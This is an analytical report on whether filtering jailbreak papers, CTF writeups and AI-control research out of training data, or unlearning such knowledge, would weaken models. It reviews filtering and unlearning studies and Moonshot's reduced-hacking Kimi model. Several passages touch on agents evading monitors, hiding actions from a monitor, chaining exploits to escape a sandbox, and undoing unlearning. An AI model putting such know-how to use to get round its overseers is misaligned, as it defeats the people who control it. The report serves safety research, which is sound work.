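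People usually describe jailbreak papers, hacking writeups and AI-control research by genre, but the developer cares about their content. A classifier can probably recognise capture-the-flag (CTF) writeups easily because they tend to follow a standard format, but filtering by genre also removes many harmless puzzles. Filtering by content keeps those puzzles but requires someone to judge how much each writeup would help an agent escape, and two experts might well disagree.

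Three of the documents need splitting, but a filter that works on whole documents can only keep or remove each one. So the developer has to either remove the news story along with the jailbreak or keep both.

### Why rare targets cause so many mistakes

In a hypothetical example, a corpus holds 1 billion documents, of which 20,000 are targets. The filter catches 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other documents.

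The filter removes 19,000 targets and leaves 1,000. It also removes 0.1% of the 999,980,000 harmless documents, or about 1 million. It removes more than fifty harmless documents for every target it removes because harmless documents far outnumber targets.

A million wrongly removed documents is only a thousandth of the corpus, and the developer would probably see no change on a general benchmark. But the mistakes won't be spread evenly. The filter will rarely flag a recipe, and is much more likely to flag a security advisory, a guide to testing a company's network, or a paper on detecting fraud. If the corpus holds 2 million documents on ordinary computer security and half of the mistakes fall among them, the filter removes a quarter of the documents on that subject.

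Lowering the threshold makes this worse. To catch 99% of the targets, leaving only 200, the developer might have to wrongly flag 1% of the rest, or about 10 million documents. It is hard to say whether catching 800 more targets justifies the extra false positives. The model may still learn the main ideas if the remaining documents repeat what the removed ones said, and if each target contains different details, removing 95% of them already removes most of the details.

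A blocklist changes these figures. Suppose it flags 98% of the targets and 1% of everything else, and the classifier then examines only what the blocklist flagged.

| Filter | Targets removed | Targets left | Harmless documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 19,000 | 1,000 | about 1,000,000 |
| Blocklist alone | 19,600 | 400 | about 10,000,000 |
| Blocklist, then classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% | 18,620 | 1,380 | about 10,000 |
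| Blocklist, then classifier that wrongly flags 5% | 18,620 | 1,380 | about 500,000 |

The clearest benefit is that the classifier has to process about 10 million documents instead of 1 billion, so the developer can afford to run a much better one. However, more of the targeted documents get through, because each stage misses some.

The row with only 10,000 harmless documents removed is too optimistic. It assumes that the classifier is as accurate on flagged documents as on the web in general. But the blocklist has already screened out easy cases such as recipes and football reports, and every document left contains suspicious words, so the classifier's error rate will be higher. The 5% in the last row is a guess, but something like it seems more realistic.

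*Deep Ignorance* reports that its biology blocklist flagged 8.42% of about 410 million pretraining documents, or roughly 35 million. On labelled test sets, the blocklist caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were targets, depending on the test set. Targets made up more than a third of those test sets and are presumably much rarer on the web, so precision there was probably far lower. The team didn't measure it because labelling enough of the corpus would have been a large job.

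They looked at samples of what the two-stage filter removed from the mid-training data. One was an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19. Another was a news report on oil prices that mentioned the pandemic. A third was a programmer's question about how to protect compiled code from reverse engineering, a security question unrelated to biology. If a biology filter can remove that by accident, a filter for AI-security texts would presumably remove many more like it.

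### A biology filter on small models

O'Brien's team trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mid-training data with more science and instructions. All the models had the same architecture and were trained on the same number of tokens, so the filter should explain most of the difference between them.

People and models can often guess the answers to WMDP's biology questions, which makes it harder to measure what the models knew. Choosing the longest option gets 46% of them right, compared with 25% by chance. The team therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly without seeing the question. They also ran a version that didn't show the model the options together. Instead, they calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer on its own and counted the most probable one as its choice.

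| Filter in pretraining | Filter in mid-training | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

The general-knowledge column is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. On biology, the filtered models scored near chance when the options were hidden but well above chance when they were shown. They may have kept some real knowledge or just guessed well. The team leans towards guessing but can't tell from the results.

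Using the blocklist alone in pretraining did no visible harm to general knowledge as long as the classifier spared some of the mid-training documents. The team's summary of *Deep Ignorance* concludes from this that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. That is reasonable for biology, but it depends on what the benchmarks measure. None of the study's general tests would reveal much about how well a model can review a firewall or find a bug in a sandbox.

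The knowledge was hard to put back into the filtered models, even with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the target papers. For comparison, the team tested circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. A small amount of the same fine-tuning undid its protection. So did fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which did not change what the filtered models knew about the subject.

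O'Brien's team suggests that getting good data might be an attacker's main obstacle, since WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. That obstacle is much smaller for AI-security texts, because anyone can download jailbreak papers and CTF writeups for free. Resistance to fine-tuning also matters less to a developer whose main worry is what the model itself knows about its oversight.

### Anthropic's smaller result

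Chen and colleagues tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared several ways of finding it:

- A small language model that they fine-tuned on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, with written instructions about what counts as harmful.
- A comparison between two models, one of which had specialised in harmful text. If it predicted a document much better than the ordinary model did, the document was probably harmful.
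- A simple classifier based on pairs of neighbouring words.
- A search for names from a list.

To test most of these classifiers, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write harmless answers to ordinary science questions, and a version of it that doesn't refuse requests write harmful answers to WMDP questions. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The large model with written instructions scored 0.96 and the small fine-tuned model 0.94. Running the large model over a whole corpus would have cost too much, so they used the small one and tried adding the large one as a second check.

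In the second check, models trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on everything, so the filter was useless. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones in the test, and that fine-tuning on examples captures a subtle definition of harm better than written instructions do. A developer building a filter for control research could easily make the same mistake. A classifier could do very well on thousands of tidy, model-written documents about evading monitors and still miss the forum threads and conference talks where people discuss the subject.

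The small classifier worked better on its own. With a threshold of 0.939, it reduced accuracy on the weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, and the team found no significant drop on tests of science, code, prose, mathematics or general knowledge. They describe this as a 33% relative reduction. Since a model that guesses at random gets 25%, they count only the accuracy above that:

- Without the filter: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above chance.
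- With the filter: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above chance.
- Share that remained: 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.67, so the filter removed about 33%.

This calculation is fair because no filter can remove lucky guesses. But "33%" can make a drop of 2.9 percentage points seem larger than it is. Each accuracy also has a margin of 0.4 points. If both are off by that much in opposite directions, the reduction could be as low as 25% or as high as 41%.

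By the same calculation, the biology result looks larger. The best filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about half of the accuracy above chance when the answer options were shown, and about 84% when they were hidden. The comparison is rough because the models, questions and subjects differ, but the effect may be larger partly because O'Brien's team removed far more text than they needed to. Anthropic's threshold was a compromise between safety and usefulness, and Chen and colleagues found that more aggressive filtering mainly damaged performance on harmless chemistry and biology. An aggressive security filter would likewise damage performance on harmless security work.

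### Removing passages instead of documents

Neil Rathi and Alec Radford propose a more precise method in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Their filter removes individual tokens and leaves the rest of the document in place. They used it to remove medicine while keeping biology, on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

They first needed labels for individual tokens, which are much harder to get than labels for documents. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, some of which respond to medical text. They labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that showed some medical activity. They then trained a small classifier that needs little compute to predict these labels. It uses the words on both sides of each token,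 because a word like "virus" could belong to medicine or to computer security.

The study tested two ways of applying the filter during training. In loss masking, the model sees the medical tokens but is not trained to predict them. In removal, a placeholder replaces the tokens, so the model doesn't see them either. Removal worked better, although it leaves gaps in the text.

By comparison, a document filter discards a lot of good text. When Rathi and Radford ran one on the same corpus, it flagged 18% of documents, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Many of the documents it kept also contained a few medical tokens. In experiments with 521-million-parameter models, token filtering reduced medical knowledge as much as document filtering did, with less harm to knowledge of biology.

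The researchers measured the effect by estimating how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one. For the largest models, it would need about 1/7,000 of the filtered model's computation to match token removal and about 1/30 to match document filtering. Both gaps widened as the models grew. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. When asked how adults usually get botulism, one of them listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

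The figure of 7,000 describes how well a model predicts medical text. It doesn't mean that the model is 7,000 times less useful to someone with a medical question. Rathi and Radford's largest model is small by current standards, and they note that larger models might learn from the few examples that get through the filter. But their results count against the idea that filtering works only on very small models, at least up to the sizes they tried.

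Rathi and Radford also found that filtering was about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training, so a developer can't rely on filtering late in training. When they randomly changed some of the labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much weaker. They could compensate by filtering more aggressively and training larger models, but the models then learned everything else somewhat less well.

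Rathi and Radford also tested whether they could teach the filtered models to refuse medical questions. The model trained with token removal refused these questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. They think the models learn to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. If so, a model trained without AI-security texts and then taught to refuse questions about attacking AI systems might also refuse defenders' questions about those systems.

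Token filtering would help with some of the borderline documents. It could cut the quoted prompt from the news story or the scorer from the repository. I expect it would help less with the monitoring manual, since a passage about a gap in a monitor may contain no unusual words. Control research mostly borrows its vocabulary from software engineering, so its passages are harder to pick out than medical ones, which use many distinctive terms. Rathi and Radford suggest that their results probably extend to text about alignment and evaluation, including planted tests and chain-of-thought monitoring, but they haven't tried it.

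### Why Anthropic did not rely on filtering

Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, has explained publicly why the company decided against relying on filtering for chemical and biological weapons. He said that removing only very specific information had a relatively small effect on what the models could do, and that broader filtering gave mixed results. Making broader filtering work would probably have meant removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would be much less useful to scientists. He acknowledged the appeal of filtering, since a model without dangerous knowledge would be little use to someone who jailbreaks it or steals its weights.

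Wei also expected filtering to become less reliable as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic tried filtering that kind of data as well, but didn't think it gave enough assurance. The company preferred classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs, partly because it can update them when someone finds a new jailbreak.

In a footnote, Wei said that the tradeoffs could be quite different for other threats. He wouldn't rule out filtering papers on AI control or other areas with little dual-use information.

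O'Brien welcomed the account but thought it left out too much to change anyone's mind by itself. He wanted to know:

- How much dangerous knowledge the filter removed, compared with how much harmless knowledge in neighbouring subjects.
- Whether Anthropic used a simple blocklist or a pipeline with several stages.
- Whether it replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects, or fine-tuned the models to recover what they had lost.
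- Whether the tests resembled textbook questions or had agents carry out tasks that experts designed.
- Whether Anthropic had run all of these experiments or had extrapolated from simpler ones.

These questions matter because Wei's account and *Deep Ignorance* may both be right. O'Brien's team removed over 8% of the documents from small models' pretraining data and tested the models with multiple-choice questions. Wei was describing models that people use, and wanted them to be "truly unhelpful" to someone trying to make a weapon. A filter can halve a model's score on a short test and still leave it capable and quite helpful to a determined user. O'Brien expects simple filters to struggle with precise interventions, though he thinks researchers know too little to say how precise a better filter could be.

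A filter for control research might also be useful even if it would be too weak to prevent weapons misuse. A malicious user can supplement a filtered model with documents, tools and other people's expertise, while a model deciding whether to evade a monitor may have only what it remembers, particularly in a closed test. But Wei's footnote is only about what he wouldn't rule out, and Anthropic hasn't published an experiment to support it.

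### Which case each literature resembles

The *International AI Safety Report* found that filtering works better on broad domains than on narrow behaviours. O'Brien's team suggests in *Deep Ignorance* that this may be because a filter can suppress precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not tendencies such as writing toxic text, which a model can show without specialist knowledge.

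They proposed this partly to explain two studies in which other teams filtered out toxic and generally harmful text. After safety training, those models were sometimes easier to attack through the prompt than models that had seen the harmful text. The results may apply to jailbreak papers too. A jailbreak exploits how a model behaves, so a model that has never read about jailbreaks will be just as vulnerable, and might be more vulnerable if reading about them helps it recognise one. Filtering could still stop the model from knowing which attacks work on a second model that reviews its actions, since that is ordinary factual knowledge. No experiment has separated these two effects for jailbreak papers.

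CTF writeups are more like biology text. They have technical vocabulary, a recognisable format and precise facts about particular flaws, so a filter could probably find most of them. But models can learn the same skills from other sources, so removing only the writeups resembles the very specific filtering that Wei found to have little effect. A developer who wants a model that is bad at hacking has to remove much more, and then faces the same problem with software engineering that Anthropic faced with chemistry and biology.

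Control research is the hardest category to match with an experiment. It resembles the biology case fairly well because it is a small body of text with many precise ideas about how monitors work and fail. Most users would not miss it, which is the point of Wei's footnote. But it is narrower than anything filtered in the three experiments, and it shares most of its vocabulary with ordinary writing about software and evaluation, so a blocklist would be much less useful.

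AI-control research comes from relatively few researchers and websites, so a developer could find much of it with a list of authors, papers and web addresses instead of a classifier. Some authors already mark their documents for exclusion. Using a list would avoid many of the mistakes in the base-rate example, because the developer would no longer be searching a billion documents for a rare kind of text. The list would miss copies, summaries and discussion elsewhere, such as an engineer's blog post explaining why a company's monitor failed to detect something. The developer would need a classifier to find those, and many of the documents it wrongly flagged would be other engineers' blog posts about monitoring.

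## Attempts to reduce hacking knowledge in released models

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced that it had made a new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, worse at hacking by changing the model's training data. Moonshot says the model is in the 3-trillion-parameter class, more than 400 times the size of the models O'Brien's team trained without biological-weapons text. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by November 4, which would let anyone with enough hardware run the model or train it further.

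### What Moonshot removed

The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot found cyber-related text had got into its mid-training data. Moonshot also found vulnerability-research tasks in its reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings where a model practises. It removed both and kept the general coding material.

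Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without these measures. It used an internal benchmark in which a model has to find and exploit software vulnerabilities in a controlled environment. The version without the measures scored 90.5% and K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, which adds that nobody had independently verified the results.

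Moonshot's data removal seems to be the closest anyone has come to trying the filtering proposal at this scale, but the match is loose. Moonshot removed cyber-related data in general, which probably included many CTF writeups along with a lot of other material. Removing the writeups alone would presumably have had a smaller effect. A test of exploiting software also doesn't measure what a model knows about jailbreak papers or control research, which are different subjects.

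### How much ability the model lost

The drop of 9.5 percentage points looks large if one counts failures and small if one counts successes. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% for the version without the measures to 19.0% for the released model, but the released model still succeeded about 90% as often (81.0% versus 90.5%).

Which of these matters more depends on what an attacker has to do. The table shows two simple cases, assuming that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

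| What the attacker needs | Without the measures | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| Success at one task in one attempt | 90.5% | 81.0% |
| Success at five tasks in a row | 61% | 35% |
| At least one success in three attempts at one task | 99.9% | 99.3% |

An agent trying to break out of a sandbox is closer to the second row, because it may need several exploits in sequence and a monitor may stop it after one failure. Someone with downloaded weights is closer to the third, because they can try again as often as they like. The same reduction could therefore be fairly useful for containing an agent but almost useless against a patient human attacker.

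Assuming that attempts are independent overstates how much retries help. A model that doesn't understand a certain kind of flaw will probably fail on it every time, so the true figures in the third row are likely lower, and the gap between them wider.

A second problem is that the benchmark was nearly too easy for the unreduced version. When a model solves nine tasks in ten, the benchmark reveals little about its performance on harder tasks, where removing data could have a larger or smaller effect. Tests of the previous model, Kimi K3, suggest how much the choice of benchmark matters. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, tested K3 on ExploitBench, which requires a model to turn a given vulnerability into a complete working exploit.

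K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, scored 24%, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. On 41 tasks involving V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run code of its choice. The most capable comparison models did so on an average of 20 tasks, though the US closed-weight models among those tested had their system-level safeguards switched off. NIST calls its results preliminary, and they don't directly measure K3.1 Pro. Still, running both of Moonshot's versions on the V8 tasks would be more informative than running another test that they mostly pass.

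Moonshot said K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor, K3. If that was on the same benchmark, K3 scored below 81.0%, and Moonshot's other improvements added more than the 9.5 points the measures removed. A developer who filters this way would get a model that hacks better than its predecessor, though less well than it would have without the filtering.

That is compatible with Moonshot's stated aim of not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If the frontier includes closed models, K3 was well short of it on the V8 tasks, and its successor could improve a great deal before reaching it. Moonshot might have met this modest aim without removing anything.

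### Removed text and removed practice

Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro with less text about hacking and also less hacking practice, so its comparison doesn't separate their effects. Text could teach a model what kinds of flaws exist, while practice teaches it to keep trying when an exploit fails and to work out why. The case for filtering the AI-security literature depends on the effect of the text.

The 9.5 points could have come entirely from the missing practice, in which case a text filter alone would have achieved nothing on this test. They could also have come entirely from the missing text. A third possibility is that text and practice partly substitute for each other. A model with either one might then score close to 90%, and only a model without both would do noticeably worse. Separating these cases takes four versions of the model:

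| Version | Cyber text in mid-training | Hacking tasks in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | Yes | Yes |
| Text removed | No | Yes |
| Practice removed | Yes | No |
| Both removed | No | No |

Moonshot's published comparison covers the first and last rows. The second row is the one that would test a filter on CTF writeups.

The first row may not exactly match the last either, since The Indian Express calls it a "similar" version. If the risk-reduction measures included any refusal training, some of the lost points could be refusals rather than failures, and anyone with the weights could train the refusals away. The agencies that tested K3 found that its safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations, which gives Moonshot an obvious reason to try changing the training data instead.

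Moonshot also seems to have started filtering late. If it left the pretraining data alone, the base model had already been trained on whatever the web crawl contained about hacking. Rathi and Radford's medical filter was much less effective when it started partway through training, and mid-training comes later still, though its text is more technical. So Moonshot's modest result isn't strong evidence against filtering from the start, which might have removed more hacking ability but also done more damage to programming.

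Moonshot says it retained general coding skills. Checking this would require scores for both versions on ordinary programming, and preferably on defensive work such as reviewing and patching code. The hacking benchmark probably measures some defensive ability, because defenders also need to find vulnerabilities. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations inspect and secure their own software, including older systems that get little attention. If K3.1 Pro lost points because it finds fewer flaws, rather than because it exploits them less well, the measures weakened it at a job Moonshot wants it to do. A benchmark that scored finding, exploiting and fixing flaws separately would show which ability declined.

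The motive may also have been partly legal. A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware and restricting tools for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. The proposal was still open for comment, and it isn't clear how it would apply to a model that anyone can download. If it does apply, Chinese developers will have a reason to show low hacking scores whether or not their models still have the knowledge.

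### Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic had described a similar effort in April 2026, when it said it had tried to "differentially reduce" cyber capabilities while training Claude Opus 4.7. The phrase presumably means reducing the model's hacking ability more than its other abilities.

Anthropic hasn't disclosed the method. It may have filtered text, left hacking tasks out of reinforcement learning, or used some form of unlearning. Wei's doubts about filtering weapons knowledge are a reason not to assume that Anthropic filtered text.

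Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, describing the tests it ran. The Opus 4.7 card can show how well the model hacks, but not how well it would have hacked without the reduction. Comparing Opus 4.7 with the next model, Opus 4.8, doesn't help much because successive models differ in many ways. Moonshot's announcement was informative, despite the internal benchmark, because it covered a second version trained without the measures.

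Opus 4.7 is therefore evidence that a leading developer thought such a reduction was worth trying, but it doesn't show whether data filtering works.

### Models that unlearned cybersecurity

Unlearning is much cheaper than training a new model on filtered data, and it can look very effective on the usual tests. For example, *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) introduces a method called PINT and applies it to Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. PINT brought the model's accuracy on the cybersecurity part of WMDP close to random guessing and lowered its general-knowledge score by only 0.2 points.

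In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), work from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap examined what such scores mean. They studied public models that other researchers had trained to unlearn cybersecurity. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that there were 23 models and 1,987 multiple-choice questions. On the standard version of the test, where a model picks a lettered option, accuracy fell towards chance and general performance held up.

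Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

An invented example shows how the two measures can disagree. Suppose a model is asked which port encrypted web traffic normally uses. Before unlearning, it gives "443" a probability of 60% and each wrong answer 5%. After unlearning, it gives "443" 3% and each wrong answer 1%, and the rest of the probability goes to irrelevant text. When shown the options A to D, it now chooses more or less at random. But it still gives the right answer three times the probability of any wrong one, and it could hardly do that consistently over hundreds of questions if the knowledge were gone.

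A very similar measure showed almost no leftover knowledge in O'Brien's filtered biology models. The comparison is rough because the subjects and models differ, and because Shone and Dunlap counted only questions that the original model had answered correctly.

### How the knowledge stays in the model

Shone and Dunlap traced the low scores to individual neurons. Each neuron in these models adds a fixed pattern to the model's running internal state, at a strength set by the neuron's activation. If unlearning makes a neuron activate far more strongly than before, its pattern can overwhelm the rest of the calculation.

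The methods that did best on the standard test seem to work by producing noise that disrupts the model's answer when the text is about cybersecurity. After unlearning, certain neurons fired 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text and stayed weak on other text. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off.

With four other methods, including gradient ascent (training in reverse on the unwanted text), the model appears to calculate the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it near the end. These methods do more collateral damage because the neurons they amplify respond to all kinds of text. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), says unlearning raised the activation of these neurons by 3 to 50 times, and by hundreds of times with one method.

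To check that these changes caused the low scores, Shone and Dunlap reversed some of them. In several models, returning a few dozen of each model's roughly 460,000 neurons to their original state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again, while restoring randomly chosen neurons did almost nothing. A few dozen neurons are unlikely to have stored all those answers, especially as a companion piece by the same programme found that models spread a fact over many neurons. More likely, the knowledge was stored elsewhere and the altered neurons kept the models from using it.

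Another experiment used models from two methods, K-FADE and CUT, where unlearning had pushed the internal state in one consistent direction. Removing only that shift made the correct answer come first 72% to 84% of the time, up from 32% to 47%. If those percentages use the same measure as the main result, these models had been below the halfway mark and so weren't among the 14. That count would then be too low, because some of the other nine models also kept much of what they seemed to have lost.

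Others had found signs of this from outside the model. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts the models were supposed to have forgotten, then tested them on others that they couldn't infer from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88% of its original level, according to 凤凰网. In their abstract, reproduced by the research programme MATS, they add that unlearning may look more robust than it is when researchers test it on facts from a separate round of fine-tuning instead of facts from pretraining. This matters here because a model would mostly be trained on jailbreak papers and control research during pretraining. More recently, researchers at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts recovered supposedly forgotten facts in 84.3% of tests in their best case, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten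 Facts* (2026).

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) sorts the possible outcomes into suppressed behaviour, weakened internal traces and true forgetting. It defines true forgetting as matching a model retrained without the unwanted data, and concludes that no existing method reliably achieves it. PINT might be an exception, because on a different benchmark it replaced forgotten facts with plausible alternatives, much as a retrained model does. But its results on the 70-billion-parameter model are accuracy scores, and Shone and Dunlap have shown that such scores can reveal little. Finding out whether PINT is an exception would require applying their measure to that model.

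### Removing knowledge before or after training

Shone and Dunlap suggest that a method which truly erased dangerous information might do badly on today's unlearning tests. In these tests, researchers give the method a collection of documents to forget, then ask the model questions about the wider subject. A model that forgot only what those documents taught could still answer many of the questions from other things it had read. To bring the model's score down to near chance, a method has to affect knowledge from outside those documents, and the easiest way may be to recognise the whole subject and disrupt it. Shone and Dunlap doubt that a trained model can fully forget this outside knowledge in cybersecurity, and propose separating the dangerous information during training.

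This favours filtering over unlearning, but filtering also depends on a definition of what to remove, and the model can learn from whatever falls outside it. K3.1 Pro's 81.0% shows how much ability can remain after a developer removes cyber data from two stages of training. That remaining ability is easier to see after filtering than after unlearning. A developer may think an unlearned model that scores near chance is safe to release or easy to contain, when a small change to its weights would bring the answers back.

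Suppressing hacking knowledge does little against someone who has the weights and can fine-tune them. A developer worried about an agent evading its monitor might still accept suppression, since the agent usually can't edit its own weights. Noise that disrupts the agent's answers might also disrupt its plans. Shone and Dunlap's study doesn't show whether it would, because it measured which answers the models favoured and not whether they could carry out an attack.

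Suppression would still be fragile for that purpose. Developers often train a model further after suppressing knowledge, and training on even harmless text can undo the suppression, as it did with circuit breaking. The backdoor-like mechanism also depends on the model recognising the subject. Control research has few distinctive words, so an unlearning method might miss much of it, or might also affect ordinary code and make the model worse at programming.

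## What defenders lose when the literature is removed

An engineer who wants help finding the gaps in a monitor needs a model that knows how monitors fail. If a developer filters control research out of the training data to make an agent worse at evading its monitor, the model also becomes less useful to that engineer. The size of the loss depends on the job, because security jobs vary in how much programming they involve.

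### Six kinds of security work

| Work | AI-security literature it draws on | Could general programming knowledge replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and patching flaws in software | CTF writeups | Largely for patching, partly for finding |
| Testing systems by attacking them | CTF writeups for ordinary software, jailbreak papers for AI models | Only partly |
| Recognising jailbreaks and prompt injection | Jailbreak papers | Hardly at all, though examples in safety training help |
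| Building monitors for AI agents | Control research | For logs and alerts, but not for an agent that tries to avoid them |
| Reviewing the security of AI agents | All three | Only for the ordinary software around the agent |
| Helping with safety research | Control research and jailbreak papers | No, though a researcher can put papers in the prompt |

The last column is a judgement, since no published experiment has removed these texts and then tested a model on this work. There is some indirect evidence about software flaws. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) collects the best scores that AI agents had reached on various benchmarks by early 2026. The top score for fixing ordinary bugs was 78.8%, on SWE-bench Verified, while the top score for fixing security flaws was only 22.3%, on SEC-bench. Both scores are out of date and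 the benchmarks differ in other ways, but a gap that large suggests that programming skill doesn't automatically carry over to security.

CyberGym, another benchmark in their list, requires both programming skill and knowledge of past flaws. An agent gets a whole software project with no hint about which functions are vulnerable. It has to follow how data moves through the program, guess where a flaw might be, and produce an input that triggers it. A good programmer can follow the data, but guessing where to look takes familiarity with many earlier flaws. CTF writeups are one source of that familiarity. Security advisories and bug fixes in public code are others, and a filter aimed at writeups would leave those in.

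Writeups probably matter more for attacking a system than for patching one. Zhuo and colleagues observe that agents still fall back on common command-line and search tools and have a limited grasp of specialised security tools. Writeups go beyond a manual's explanation of such a tool by showing when an experienced player uses it and what the player tries next when it finds nothing.

Anyone testing an AI model needs to know about jailbreaks. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse with a team that had expertise in both attacking AI models and biosecurity. OpenAI gave the team unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without certain guardrails, and access to the reasoning of its monitoring models. The institute evidently thought its testers needed experience with attacks on AI as well as this inside information, so a filtered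 model with the same information in its prompt would presumably be a weak substitute for them.

Removing the literature may only slightly weaken a model's ability to recognise jailbreaks, because developers put examples into safety training anyway. But a filtered model would probably be worse at explaining why an attempt worked and at judging whether a proposed fix covers similar attempts, and someone repairing a chatbot needs both.

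An engineer who asks a model to write a monitor for a coding agent may not notice that anything is missing. A model that knows only programming could record every command and raise an alert for the obviously dangerous ones. It might not consider that an agent could spread a harmful action over many harmless-looking steps, which Zhuo and colleagues give as a reason why checks on single prompts and responses fail. It also might not suggest testing the monitor against a model instructed to evade it. An expert would ask about both, so filtering would do the most damage to engineers who are new to the subject.

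Reviewing an agent's security combines all of this. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one of them could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. A reviewer who understood the software but had never thought about agents avoiding their monitors might have filed that vulnerability as a minor bug.

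### What models gain from extra security text

Several teams have further trained finished models on security text, and their results give a rough idea of how useful such text is.

In *RedSage*, Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) started from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They trained a classifier to find security text in a web corpus of about 15 trillion tokens, and it picked out 125 million documents with 89.8 billion tokens, roughly 0.6% of the corpus. They removed duplicates, mixed in some general educational text and trained the model on 11.7 billion tokens of the result. They also trained it on a much smaller collection of good sources, including catalogues of known weaknesses, tool manuals, hacking tutorials and penetration-testing writeups. One source was a website of writeups and CTF notes, so the collection contained some of the text that a filter on AI-security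 literature would remove.

Suryanto and colleagues tested their model and two earlier ones, Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B and Trend Micro's Primus, on the same nine sets of security questions.

| Model | Starting model | Text added in continued pretraining | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-Sec-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 billion tokens | 75.4% | 76.9% |
| Primus | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | under 3 billion tokens | 68.5% | 71.7% |
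| RedSage | Qwen3-8B | about 12 billion tokens | 80.8% | 84.6% |

Primus was tested without worked examples and the other two models with five, so its scores aren't comparable with theirs. But each model improved on its own starting point by 1.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

The gains were uneven across tests. About 80% of RedSage's improvement came from two of the nine. One asks the model to match a published vulnerability to the general type of weakness behind it, and accuracy rose from 63.5% to 78.4%. The other is part of a benchmark about industrial control systems, and accuracy rose from 75.1% to 87.2%. The average gain on the remaining seven tests was just under one point. Foundation-Sec-8B also got most of its improvement from the vulnerability-matching test. That test requires knowledge of a catalogue of weakness types, which programming experience doesn't teach. But a filter on jailbreak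 papers, CTF writeups and control research wouldn't remove such catalogues.

The team's own benchmark has a category for offensive skills, with questions that a language model wrote from the tutorials and writeups in the collection. Qwen3-8B's accuracy in this category rose only from 88.2% to 88.7% after it trained on those documents. The gain is more likely small because the model had already learned most of what they contain than because writeups are nearly worthless. Its developer had trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which probably included many of the same public pages.

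This is the main reason why a gain from adding text is a poor measure of the loss from removing it. An invented example makes the difference clear:

| Security text in training | Score on a security test |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| The usual amount | 80% |
| The usual amount plus a large extra helping | 84% |

A model learns far more from the first documents on a subject than from the last ones, so removing all of them lowers its score by 25 points, while adding more to an ordinary model raises it by 4.

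The published gains could also overstate the loss. The three teams added security text of every kind, while the filter would remove only part of it. If manuals and advisories cover most of what the writeups explain, removing the writeups might take the model from 80% to 79%. The published gains are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the loss.

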